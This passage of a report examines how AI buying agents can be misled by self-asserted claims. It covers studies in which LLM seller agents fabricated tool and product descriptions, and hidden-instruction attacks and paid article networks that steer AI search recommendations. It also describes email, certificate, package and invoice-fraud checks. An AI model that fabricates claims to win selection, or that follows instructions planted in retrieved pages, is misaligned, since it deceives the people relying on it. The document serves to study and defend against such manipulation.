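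Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the fields claimed in a description were missing from the seller's own record. Sellers also copied the most popular descriptions, and by one round six tools had copied the opening sentence of a product-data tool's description. Averaged over the two buyers, the success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. The most capable Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%.

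One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details, which could answer none of the 360 questions. No buyer chose it while its description said that it held contact details. In the fourth round of rewriting, its Gemini seller described it as a tool for product data, and it was chosen 10 times, then as many as 53 times in a later round. The seller twice went back to describing a contact database, and each time the tool was not chosen again until the seller copied the product tools' descriptions. With the same buyer and each of the other four seller models, the tool's description was honest at the end of the run, and the buyer did not choose it.

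### Why list position decides when claims are identical

If ten descriptions make the same claims, the text gives the buyer no reason to prefer any of them. The buyer still has to choose one, so something unrelated to quality determines the choice. Buyers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash usually went by list order, taking the first tool for 61% to 79% of questions.

Because the order was random, each of the ten Amazon tools was equally likely to be first, so a buyer that always took the first tool would succeed as often as the average tool does. The tools' average success rate is 28%, very close to what the buyers achieved.

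A more suspicious buyer would have done no better, because disbelieving all ten descriptions would not have shown it which two tools were good. This may be partly why Wang's study of tool registries, as Tang and colleagues report, found that warning buyers has little effect. A warning did help the models that Robinson and colleagues tested, but those models had their own view of the options to fall back on.

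Real shops don't shuffle their lists for each customer, so a seller can profit by buying or gaming its position. Allouah and colleagues found large position effects even when the listings differed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a typical product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Instructing the models to ignore position made little difference, and the effects persisted when they read a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page.

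Buying agents can also break ties by how quickly sellers respond. When Bansal and colleagues offered three identical businesses, the stronger models showed almost no preference for any position in the search results, but every model favoured the first business to send a proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Some agents accepted the first offer without waiting for a second.

The collapse in the tool market depends on how little information the buyers had. The researchers hid vendors' names, usage counts and technical specifications, and each session ended as soon as the buyer called a tool. A real agent could notice that the answer was missing, try another tool and remember the result. The experiment therefore shows what happens when self-asserted text is the only evidence. Tang and colleagues propose that the platform, which can observe its tools running, publish beside each tool's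 description a record of what the tool returns. Buyers could then compare the claim with a bound field.

### Asking the sellers to be honest

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the seller's prompt. Tang and colleagues reran their Amazon market with Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers and Claude Code as the buyer, adding a sentence that told sellers to describe only what their tools return. In the fifth to ninth rounds of rewriting, the buyer succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 41% under the original prompt. When the prompt instead told sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected, the success rate fell to 30%.

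Yang and colleagues had much less success with the same idea. Their merchants, running on four older models, saw only some of a product's true attributes and wrote listings to compete with rivals. Even with a standard honesty instruction, when merchants were under pressure to win sales, 63% to 80% of the attributes they added were not supported by the product's full record. The researchers then tried six wordings, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only an explicit warning about losing reputation substantially reduced fabrication, and only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

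The two experiments used different models and also set up their sellers differently. Tang's sellers could copy from a real output record, while Yang's had gaps to fill and a prompt that pushed them to win. A buyer can't count on a seller's agent having either version of the instruction, because the seller writes the agent's prompt.

### Making the seller stake money on its claim

A platform can instead make lying expensive. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. Each product is of high or low quality, and buyers learn which only after they pay. In one version, buyers can see sellers' past ratings. In the other, a seller can also attach a *warrant* to a listing, a deposit that it forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. The deposit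 on a claim of high quality is $8, and a challenge costs the buyer $1.

| What the seller delivers | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised as high | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, advertised as low | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high, no challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality, advertised as high, successful challenge to a warrant | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false warranted claim with probability *p*, a seller who makes one earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars. That is less than the $4 an honest seller earns whenever *p* is above 1/4. A buyer should expect to gain from a challenge if it thinks the chance that the claim is false is more than one in eight, because the expected payment then exceeds the $1 cost.

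With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 sales per run, about 13% of the total, involved low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. With warrants, the average fell to 14.0, or 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains almost doubled.

The comparison with ratings is unfair, however, because buyers had far more money than they could spend and bought every item listed, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. The experiment shows that warrants reduced lying among these sellers, but it provides little evidence about how warrants compare with ratings that buyers act on. It also used a single model, GPT-4o, and five runs for each condition. Sellers choose whether to attach a warrant, so a dishonest seller can leave it off. The deposit fully protects buyers only if they refuse claims of high quality that come without a warrant.

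Lei and colleagues also gave sellers messages about financial pressure. Warrants almost eliminated false sales when the pressure came from platform fees or debt. In a price war, however, sellers made 8.0 false sales per run with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Ratings when one seller has many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which buyers could refuse every car, so ratings could matter. The market had twelve sellers and twelve buyers and ran for 50 rounds, with one fraudster controlling up to nine of the seller accounts. Each fraudulent account advertised poor cars as better ones in a different writing style. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a fraudulent account's reputation fell below 0.3, the fraudster replaced it with a new account, which started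 at 0.8.

Buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 avoided much of the fraud. The fraudster took less than 5% of revenue with three fraudulent accounts and 10% to 17% with nine. But buyers also made fewer purchases as fraud increased, which hurts honest sellers. Honest sellers' reputations stayed near perfect while those of fraudulent accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't systematically use this difference in reputation. Replacing fraudulent accounts also makes the difference harder to use, because a new account at 0.8 looks much more like an honest seller than the account it replaced.

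A more careful prompt, the "Skeptical Guardian", gave buyers the usual price range for each grade of car. It also included a warning that some sellers lie and an instruction to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. With Gemini buyers and six fraudulent accounts, it cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30%, while the number of sales stayed similar. The price ranges give the buyer evidence that doesn't come from the seller, but they only help catch a liar whose price doesn't fit the claimed grade. A fraudster who calls a poor car "mint" and charges the usual price for a mint car passes that check.

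Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a buyer in this market. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92% even as the number of fraudulent accounts in training grew from three to about seven. Its rate of purchases from the fraudster was still 11%. The training opponents were copies of a fixed model, so the result doesn't show how the buyer would fare against a fraudster that adapts to it.

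### Penalties that don't require the platform to know the truth

Warrants need somebody to establish whether a claim was false. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that see only customers' complaints, some of which come from buyers whom nobody misled. After each round, the platform reduces a seller's reputation by

penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

*r* is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, *D* is its complaint rate, and *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold *τ* is the complaint rate the platform tolerates, set a little above the rate an honest seller would attract by mistake. The last factor, *λ*, makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less and so the same lie produces fewer complaints.

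In the simulation, the threshold *τ* was about 0.075 and *λ* was about 3.6. A seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. A rate of 17.5% exceeds the threshold by 0.10, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c* and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28*c*. The platform can estimate the threshold from complaint rates across the market if near-honest sellers are the largest group. It cannot estimate *λ* from complaints because it cannot observe which buyers were misled, so the researchers had to assume how quickly scrutiny declines.

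Because the penalty had a threshold, honest sellers kept all of their sales, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under three established methods of tracking complaints or reputation. Consumers were also better off overall than under any alternative, mainly because dishonest sellers sold less.

The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They fabricated much less only when the researchers added a note to a merchant's prompt after its score fell, suggesting that it reconsider whatever might have reduced its sales. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A platform that doesn't run its merchants' agents could impose the penalty but couldn't add the note to their prompts.

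A calculating liar can also stay just below the threshold. If 5% of satisfied buyers and 50% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead a fraction *f* of its buyers without penalty as long as

0.05 + 0.45*f* ≤ 0.075

which allows it to mislead about 5.6% of them. If only 10% of misled buyers complain, perhaps because they never discover that the filter is not hospital grade, the limit rises to 50%. At 7.5% or below, the complaints no longer reveal any amount of lying. The simulated merchants also kept the same identity throughout, so the penalty remains untested against a seller that can abandon a damaged account and start again at 0.8.

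## What search engines learned from pages that describe themselves

Search engines had to choose among self-interested descriptions long before buying agents did. A program called a crawler copies web pages, and the search engine ranks the copies when somebody types a query. Page owners wrote the text that the ranking depended on, and many of them earned money from visitors.

Early search engines ranked a page mainly by its own words. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 catalogue of tricks for ranking higher than a page deserves, give a simplified version of the usual formula:

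score = (share of the page's words that match) × (all pages / pages containing the word)

If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears on 4 of 40 pages, the score is 0.2 × 10 = 2. An owner who types "apple" ten more times raises its share to 16 of 40 words and doubles the score without making the page more useful.

The keywords meta tag, a line in a page's code where the owner lists the page's topics, made it easier for owners to misdescribe their pages. Browsers don't display the tag, so an owner could fill it with popular but irrelevant words without putting off visitors. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), the paper that introduced Google, says that metadata had "largely failed" in web search because people abused any text that visitors could not see. Google (2009) confirmed that its web search had ignored the keywords tag for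 years. In its example, Bob adds the name of Alice's company to his own keywords tag, which doesn't affect his ranking.

Google still sometimes displayed the description tag, a summary written by the page's owner, beneath a search result, but did not use it for ranking. Its Search Appliance, a separate product for businesses, could still match meta tags. Using the tags there makes sense if the people labelling a firm's documents have little to gain from mislabelling them.

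### Text that only the crawler sees

An owner who stuffs the visible page with keywords may drive visitors away. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe several ways owners hid such material from visitors. Some wrote white text on a white background, or attached links to transparent images one pixel wide. Others used *cloaking*, in which the web server recognises a crawler by its network address or by the name in its request, and sends it a different page from the one visitors get. White-on-white text has outlasted the search engines it was meant for. Walsh (2026) notes in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that it has now turned up in a US court filing.

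A search engine can catch cloaking by having its crawler pose as an ordinary browser and comparing the page it receives with the one sent to the crawler. Some sites sent crawlers a copy without advertisements and menus, which made indexing easier, so a difference between the two versions does not prove deceit. Google's current spam policies therefore prohibit showing search engines different content when the purpose is to manipulate rankings and mislead users. They allow collapsible sections, text for screen readers, and paywalls that let Google see the full article that subscribers see.

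These rules bring the crawler's view closer to the visitor's, but an owner can still write something false in large black letters.

### Judging a page by its links

Brin and Page turned to what other people's pages revealed. Google credited the words of a link to the page it pointed to, because those words often described the page more accurately than its owner did. It also used links to calculate a score, PageRank. If pages *T*₁ to *T*ₙ link to page *A*, and *C*(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*, then

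PR(*A*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [PR(*T*₁)/*C*(*T*₁) + … + PR(*T*ₙ)/*C*(*T*ₙ)]

The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85. The formula models a bored web user who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. (Brin and Page describe the scores as probabilities that add up to one, which requires dividing the first term by the number of pages. This changes every score by the same factor.)

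Suppose one page with a score of 2 has four links, and another with a score of 0.5 has one. If both link to *A*, *A*'s score is 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that many others link to, and for less if it is one of hundreds on the page.

The owner of a web page can add any number of keywords to it without anyone's help, but has to persuade someone else to link to it, unless they also own the linking page.

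### A thousand witnesses with one owner

The formula gives every page at least 0.15, even if nothing links to it. An owner can exploit this by creating 1,000 pages, each with a single link to a target page:

PR(target) = 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × 0.15 = 127.65

That is 851 times the minimum. A page would need 150 honest links to match it, each from a page that has a score of 1 and links to nothing else. The owner can raise the score further by linking the target back to all 1,000 pages, an arrangement that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call optimal. Each of those pages then receives a share of the target's score and returns most of it, bringing the target's score to 460, about 3,067 times the minimum.

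Such *link farms* were once prohibitively expensive, but they became common as domain names and web hosting got cheaper. Links were then no longer a costly signal in Spence's sense. In a sample of 748 sites from 2003, 18% were spam. Among the 665 sites in the second-highest band of PageRank, the estimated share was almost 20%, so a high score did not guarantee that a site was honest.

Links from independent pages can mislead too. Spammers posted links in the comments on other people's blogs. They also bought expired domain names that other sites still linked to, although those sites had been honestly recommending the previous owner. Google's policies now list this use of expired domains as abuse, with the example of casino content on a former elementary school's site.

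### Starting from vetted pages

Brin and Page had noticed a possible defence in 1998. If the bored user jumps only to a chosen group of pages, they wrote, it can become nearly impossible to mislead the system deliberately. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, developed this idea. A human expert inspects a small set of "seed" sites, and trust spreads outward from the good ones:

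Trust(*A*) = (1 − *d*) × *v*(*A*) + *d* × [Trust(*T*₁)/*C*(*T*₁) + … + Trust(*T*ₙ)/*C*(*T*ₙ)]

Here *v*(*A*) is the page's share of the starting trust, which is zero for every page outside the approved seeds. The 1,000 farm pages now start with no trust, so they have none to pass on to the target.

The method relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones. Because they sometimes do, trust shrinks with each step from the seeds, and a page with many links passes less through each. If a spammer posts a comment linking to the target on a page with a trust score of 1, and that link is one of 50 on the page, the target gets 0.85/50 = 0.017. The spammer can raise this to about 0.061 by circulating the trust through the farm, but no further, however many pages the farm has. To gain more, the spammer has to get more links from trusted pages.

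Gyöngyi and colleagues evaluated the method on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They found that fewer than 200 good seed sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web. Unmoderated message boards remained a weakness, as did "honey pots", useful pages that attract honest links and contain hidden links to spam. The formula also gives a new, honest shop a score of zero, the same as the farm's, if no trusted page links to it.

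### Structured data under conditions

Machine-readable descriptions eventually returned to web search as *structured data*. The owner of a recipe page, for example, can label 4.7 as the average rating and 123 as the number of reviews. Google may then show stars beside the page in its search results, a display it calls a rich result.

Google's *General structured data guidelines* currently tell site owners who use these labels: "Don't mark up content that is not visible to readers of the page." They also forbid fake reviews and false claims of affiliation. Google's introduction to structured data applies the visibility rule "even if the information is accurate", so the rule concerns visibility rather than truth. Customers and competitors can dispute a rating they can see, which makes a lie more likely to be caught there than in a keywords tag. That protection weakens if agents do the shopping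 and nobody looks at the page.

Google's usual penalty for bad structured data is a manual action that makes the page ineligible for rich results but does not lower its ranking. A site with no genuine star ratings therefore risks little by faking them, unless Google also treats the page as spam.

Google considers who controls a business's reviews when deciding whether to show them as stars in search results. Google (2019) announced that it would stop showing stars for reviews of a business or organisation on that business's own website. It called such reviews "self-serving", even when they came through another company's widget, because the business had chosen to embed it. Google's *Review snippet (Review, AggregateRating) structured data* now makes pages with business or organisation markup ineligible for stars if the reviewed entity "controls the reviews about itself". Independent review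 sites can still show stars for the same business.

Under this rule, a restaurant with excellent, genuine reviews loses its stars along with a restaurant that invented its reviews, so Google doesn't have to work out which is which. The rule doesn't cover product markup. A purifier manufacturer can't get stars for the company from reviews on its own website, but may get them for a purifier on the same site. Google does prohibit fake reviews in product markup, and in July 2026 it added an explicit ban on fake or undisclosed incentivised reviews, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Review Snippets Prohibits Fake or Undisclosed Incentivized Reviews* (2026) reported. To enforce that ban, Google has to find out whether a reviewer was paid.

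### The contest moves to AI answers

An AI search engine retrieves pages and uses a language model to write one answer from them, so a page's own wording can once again determine whether people hear about it. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this on commercial systems in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They published pages for fictitious cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot for a recommendation. Without manipulation, Copilot recommended a fake camera in 34.0% of trials against real brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. With hidden instructions on the fake camera's page, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

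Commands were the most effective method in search, but not the only one. Models were also tested on choosing among plugins, which are outside tools described by their own providers. Ordinary praise did not sway them, but highly exaggerated claims did, even without an instruction to choose the plugin. The researchers find it unclear where such persuasion becomes abuse, because matching a page's wording to likely queries is accepted practice in search optimisation.

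Sellers who manipulate a model's recommendations can face a prisoner's dilemma. In a test with four competing products, each seller gained by manipulating the model, whatever the others did. But as more sellers did so, all of them received fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus often declined to recommend anything when it faced several attacks at once.

Those systems are now old, and the researchers had to tell the search engines which website to look at because the fake pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find. In a separate test, they influenced answers to a general query by using a page that already ranked highly. A seller without such a page would first have to get one into the results.

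### A link farm for AI answers

Sellers can now pay for that step. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles for clients, a service known as generative engine optimisation. The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched those accounts' articles for other clients' names, found more accounts that way, and kept those whose posting looked coordinated. They identified 3,755 accounts on three publishing platforms, analysed 1,985 of them, and classified 466,357 articles as paid promotion. The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, they had a median of nine followers.

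In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for recommendations in categories that the network promoted. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5% came from accounts they had identified. The figure rises to 20% if it includes copies on other sites and any pages that name the client, some of which are genuine coverage. The questions imitated the network's headlines, so neither figure describes AI answers in general.

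In a further test with 14 clients and eight assistants, 52% of answers named the client, while 68% named a leading brand in the same category. The test didn't include similar small brands that hadn't paid for articles, so it doesn't show how many of the client mentions the articles caused.

One case shows the influence more directly. Asked three times to rank road bikes, Baidu's Wenxin assistant twice described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 mentioned the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. On Bilibili, 107 accounts had published articles with the phrase in their titles.

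An assistant that counts sources would treat those accounts as 107 independent sources. If one independent recommendation doubles the odds that a bike is good, ten such recommendations multiply the odds by 1,024. Ten articles from one paid campaign should count as one recommendation at most, as should a supplier's repeated claims.

### How search companies and researchers have responded

On May 15, 2026, Google expanded its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate its generative AI responses, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The article describes the change as an extension of existing rules, not a new set of rules. In China, a consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 showed a vendor getting major assistants to recommend a product that did not exist. The internet regulator then began a campaign that named malicious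 optimisation as a form of data poisoning.

Some proposed defences examine the text. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* describes a prompt that makes the model grade each search result as usable, suspicious or unusable before it decides what to cite. The model can consult only the text of the results and a library of past experience, so it may find little to flag in a paid article that reads like an ordinary buyer's guide. Tang, Wang and colleagues conclude that defences based on content alone are insufficient, and that platforms need to look at how accounts behave. When several accounts promote the same obscure brand on the same day, their behaviour shows coordination that no single article reveals.

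*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) recommends that AI search engines rely more on popular and reputable sources, as traditional ones do. Like TrustRank, this approach is vulnerable to spammers who post on trusted sites. The Chinese network published on large, established platforms, including one run by Baidu, much as earlier spammers posted on trusted message boards. Google prohibits outside content that exploits a host site's reputation, but exempts sites designed for user-generated content. Its rules on user-generated spam and mass-produced pages can still apply there if Google recognises the articles as spam.

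### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

When a search engine ranks a page wrongly, the person searching still sees the other results and can notice that the top one looks dubious. *GEO-Flag* (2026), which introduces a detector for optimised pages, observes that a single AI answer makes competing sources and their origins less visible. A buying agent also acts on its choice. If one search result in ten is fraudulent, a person may lose a few seconds skipping it, but an agent that picked from those results at random and paid $7,200 for forty purifiers would lose an average of $720 per order.

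Google could also ignore the keywords tag because it still had the visible page and the links from other sites. An agent often has only what the supplier says. It also can't easily see the patterns that expose a link farm or a network of paid accounts, since it may read only a few listings for a single order. The marketplace can find these patterns more easily because it can compare all its sellers over months.

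Search companies can also fix mistakes by demoting a page once they discover the trick. Demoting a fraudulent supplier protects the next buyer, but it does not recover the $7,200.

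## Names, senders and bank details that a party supplies about itself

Instead of running a fake shop, a thief can take that $7,200 by posing as a supplier the office already owes. Phishing and invoice fraud both work this way, because the recipient treats a label the sender chose, such as a company name, as proof of identity. These labels are usually accurate, so relying on them works until somebody copies one.

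To recognise a supplier, an agent needs an identifier that an impostor can't use and a trustworthy record of which identifier belongs to that supplier. Existing checks for email, websites and software registries mostly provide the identifier and leave the recipient to supply the record.

### What an email proves about its sender

The "From" line of an email contains an address and a display name, such as "Northway Air Accounts", which the sender can set to anything. The message also has an envelope address, which readers rarely see, where mail servers return undeliverable mail. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)*, points out that the older mail protocols let a sending computer use any envelope address.

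SPF lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the envelope address's domain and checks that the sending server is on it. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending system adds a cryptographic signature to the message and names a signing domain, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key that the domain has published.

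Neither SPF nor DKIM checks the address the reader sees. A thief who owns mailer.example can put the supplier's address in the From line, use mailer.example in the envelope and the signature, and pass both checks. DMARC closes this gap. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current standard, under which a message passes only if the domain in the From line matches a domain that SPF or DKIM has validated. By default the two domains only have to belong to the same organisation, so news.northway.example matches northway.example.

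Suppose the real supplier uses northway.example. The table shows how five messages with the display name "Northway Air Accounts" would fare.

| Message | Domain in the From line | SPF and DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | northway.example | Pass | Pass |
| Forged address | northway.example | Pass, for the thief's own domain | Fail |
| Lookalike domain | northway-air.example | Pass | Pass |
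| Unrelated domain | mailer.example | Pass | Pass |
| Thief using the supplier's hacked mailbox | northway.example | Pass | Pass |

A thief who registers a lookalike domain can authorise a server to send mail for it. All three checks then correctly confirm that the domain's owner approved the message. Herr and Levine say that DMARC does not cover lookalike domains or false display names, and they caution that a pass is not a judgement about the message or the domain's owner. Mail from a hacked mailbox also passes, because it comes from the supplier's system.

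DMARC also doesn't check the part of the address before the @ sign. If a small supplier writes from a free email service, a pass shows that the message came from the service but not which customer sent it. The agent has to rely on the service to stop its customers from using one another's addresses.

Failing email authentication doesn't prove that a message is fraudulent, because some authorised messages fail. A domain's owner can ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails, but doesn't have to, and receivers may ignore the request. So an agent can't assume that every message in its inbox has passed. It should get the result from its principal's mail server and have ordinary software compare the validated domain, character by character, with the one on file for the supplier. This comparison detects lookalike and unrelated domains, but not messages sent from the supplier's own mailbox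 after it has been hacked.

### A genuine certificate for another Stripe

A website's certificate ties its domain to a cryptographic key. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. For an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, it also checks that the applicant is a legally registered company. Browsers used to display that company's name in the address bar.

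In 2017 Ian Carroll tested how far the company name on an EV certificate could be trusted by registering a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtaining a certificate for it. The well-known payment processor of that name is a Delaware company. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll's estimate that the process took less than an hour and cost about $177. Willison (2017) noted in *12th December 2017* that Safari made the problem worse by displaying the company name in place of the web address. Safari users visiting Carroll's site therefore could not see the one identifier that distinguished it from the payment processor's.

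The certificate authority, Comodo, had made no mistake. Helme's *The power to revoke lies with the CA* explains that the certificate was valid because registered company names are not globally unique. Comodo revoked it anyway in March 2018, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*. By April another authority had issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company. Ryan Sleevi wrote in a mailing-list discussion that this certificate also complied fully with the EV rules (Carroll and Sleevi, 2018).

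Visitors seem to have made little use of the company name anyway. Google researchers led by Christopher Thompson reported in 2019 that, in a field experiment, people behaved much the same when Chrome didn't show it. Apple had already removed the name from Safari on iPhones, according to Hunt's *Extended Validation Certificates are Dead*.

An agent could make better use of an EV certificate than a hurried person does, because the certificate also contains the company's registration number and place of incorporation. But these details help only if the agent already knows the right company's number. Otherwise it learns only that some company called Stripe controls the site.

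### Apps that copy a name and a logo

OAuth is the protocol behind the screens that ask people whether an app may, for example, read their calendar. The app, called a client in OAuth, must first register with the service that holds the account. *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* (Richer, 2015) describes a way to automate registration. The app sends its name, logo, links to its policies, and a redirect address. Once the user approves, the service sends the user's browser to that address with a code that the app exchanges for access.

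The standard requires services to "treat all client metadata as self-asserted" unless it arrives in a software statement, a signed file in which an issuer vouches for the details. A rogue app can easily copy a well-known app's name and logo. It gains nothing by copying the redirect address too, because the code would then go to the real app.

Richer suggests cross-checks that use this difference. A service could refuse an app that presents a known program's identifier with a different redirect address. It could warn users when an app's logo and redirect address are on different sites, although a rogue app can evade this check by hosting a copy of the logo on its own site. It could also warn users about newly registered apps that no user has trusted yet. A rogue app can't fake its registration date, because the service records it, but the app can register early and wait.

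Even a valid software statement doesn't identify the app that presents it. Developers typically ship the same statement with every copy of their program, so anyone with a copy can extract it and send it. Richer therefore treats the statement as the app's own claim, even though the issuer signed it. The signature shows that the issuer vouched for some program, but the service still has to work out whether the app sending the statement is that program.

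### Borrowed repositories and token names

Anyone who publishes a package on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, can list any web address as the home of its source code. They could link a new package to a popular project on GitHub, where programmers share code, and borrow that project's reputation, including its thousands of "stars" from users.

PyPI's *Project Metadata* describes how the registry separates data it manages, such as the list of accounts that control a project, from data that authors supply. PyPI marks which author-supplied items it verified at upload. It verifies repository links through Trusted Publishing, in which a service such as GitHub runs the upload and PyPI confirms which repository it came from. PyPI displays a repository's stars only if it has verified the link, so an impostor who links to a popular repository but can't publish from it can't display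 its stars.

PyPI labels an author's email address as verified if it matches a public, verified address on one of the project's accounts. It doesn't check whether the package's stated licence or categories are accurate.

A verified link on PyPI shows only that the package's owner controlled the address at the time of upload. PyPI never repeats the check, so the "verified" label remains even if someone else later takes over the address. A malicious author can also get the label by publishing from their own repository. An agent should treat the label as evidence that the package and the repository belong together, but not that either is safe.

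A missing label means even less, since many honest authors upload by other routes. One complaint on PyPI's issue tracker, *Important project links are pushed down into the "unverified details" section*, is about this disadvantage to honest projects. PyPI (2026) has since begun a redesign that includes a security tab showing evidence of a package's origin, with warnings where appropriate.

Blockchain tokens have no built-in equivalent of a verified label. A token is a small program, called a contract, and whoever creates it chooses its name. Ethereum's common token standard, ERC-20, makes the name and symbol optional and doesn't require them to be unique, so anyone can create another "USD Coin". The contract's address distinguishes the original from the copies. If an agent sells something for 7,200 USD Coin and checks only the name of the tokens it receives, the buyer can pay with a copy that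 cost almost nothing to make. The agent should compare the contract address with one that its principal or the coin's issuer has supplied.

### An invoice with new bank details

In business email compromise, criminals use a hacked or imitated business email account to redirect payments. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 such complaints, with losses of $3.05 billion, up 10% from 2024. Only investment fraud cost more. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint. These figures include property purchases as well as invoices, and leave out victims who didn't report.

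Suppose the purifier supplier emails the office an invoice for $7,200 and mentions that it has changed banks. Leaving aside any hidden instructions in the email, an agent can process it as follows:

1. It matches the domain that DMARC validated to a supplier on file, ignoring the display name.
2. It uses the order number on the invoice to find the office's own order, for forty purifiers at $180 each.
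3. It treats the stated amount as a request. The storeroom has received thirty purifiers, so the agent approves no more than 30 × $180 = $5,400 and queries the rest.
4. It compares the bank account on the invoice with the one in the supplier's record. They differ, so it holds the payment.
5. Somebody at the office calls the supplier on a phone number already on file. If the supplier confirms the change, the office updates the record, and the agent pays the account listed there.

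The agent can read the amount from the invoice because the supplier is entitled to ask for money, and the office's records limit how much the office can lose to a false figure. But the order contains nothing that would reveal a false bank account. The whole payment would go to a thief, and the office might still owe the supplier.

The agent has to confirm the bank details through a channel separate from the email that supplied them. A thief who controls the supplier's mailbox will answer replies to that email and calls to the phone number in its signature. If the supplier sells through a marketplace that verifies bank accounts, the agent can check the supplier's profile there instead of calling.

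These checks needn't slow down many payments. If 40 of 10,000 invoices come from suppliers that really have changed banks and 10 come from thieves, the office makes 50 calls. Those calls delay about 0.4% of honest invoices, and one in five stops a theft.

The rule fails if the record itself is wrong. A thief can get their own account into it by posing as a new supplier or by persuading an employee to accept a false change. For a one-off purchase, there may be no record at all. According to the FBI, a Missouri house buyer received an email in March 2025 that seemed to come from the title company handling the sale and gave instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI got the receiving account frozen.

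A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank questioned the transfer because of the earlier case, which the Oregon office had no way of knowing about, and the sending bank recalled the money.

### Asking the bank who owns the account

Banks also know the name of each account's holder. In 2020, Britain's largest banks began checking it against the name the payer enters, under a scheme called Confirmation of Payee. Since October 2025, the European Union's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check for free.

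Before the payer approves a transfer, the payer's bank sends the payee's name and account number to the payee's bank. The reply says whether the name matches, closely matches or doesn't match, or that it could not be checked. If it closely matches, the payer sees the account holder's name. The payer can go ahead whatever the result. In the EU, a bank that fails to make the check must refund the payer if the money goes to the wrong account as a result.

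An agent can easily misuse this check by copying both the name and the account number from a false invoice. It is then comparing the thief's account with the thief's own description of it, and the bank will report a match. The name has to come from the office's order or supplier record.

Even then, a match shows only that the account holder has that name. A thief could register a company with the same name as the supplier, as Carroll did with Stripe, and open an account for it. The EU regulation partly addresses this by letting banks check a company's tax number or another unique identifier instead, where both banks support it, but neither check can show that the debt is real.

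A mismatch is more informative than a match. In the Missouri case, the account belonged to another fraud victim, whom criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. If the account was in that person's name, checking it against the title company's name would have shown a mismatch.

Companies in the EU can opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches. An office whose agent pays invoices this way should make sure it hasn't opted out.

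The checks' overall effect on fraud is hard to measure. According to the industry body UK Finance, criminals in Britain still took about £450 million in 2024 by tricking people into making payments, more than four years after the checks began. Losses might have been higher without the checks. The total also includes purchases of goods that never arrived, where the victim intended to pay the account's holder and the name could match.

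### An assistant that accepted its owner's name from a stranger

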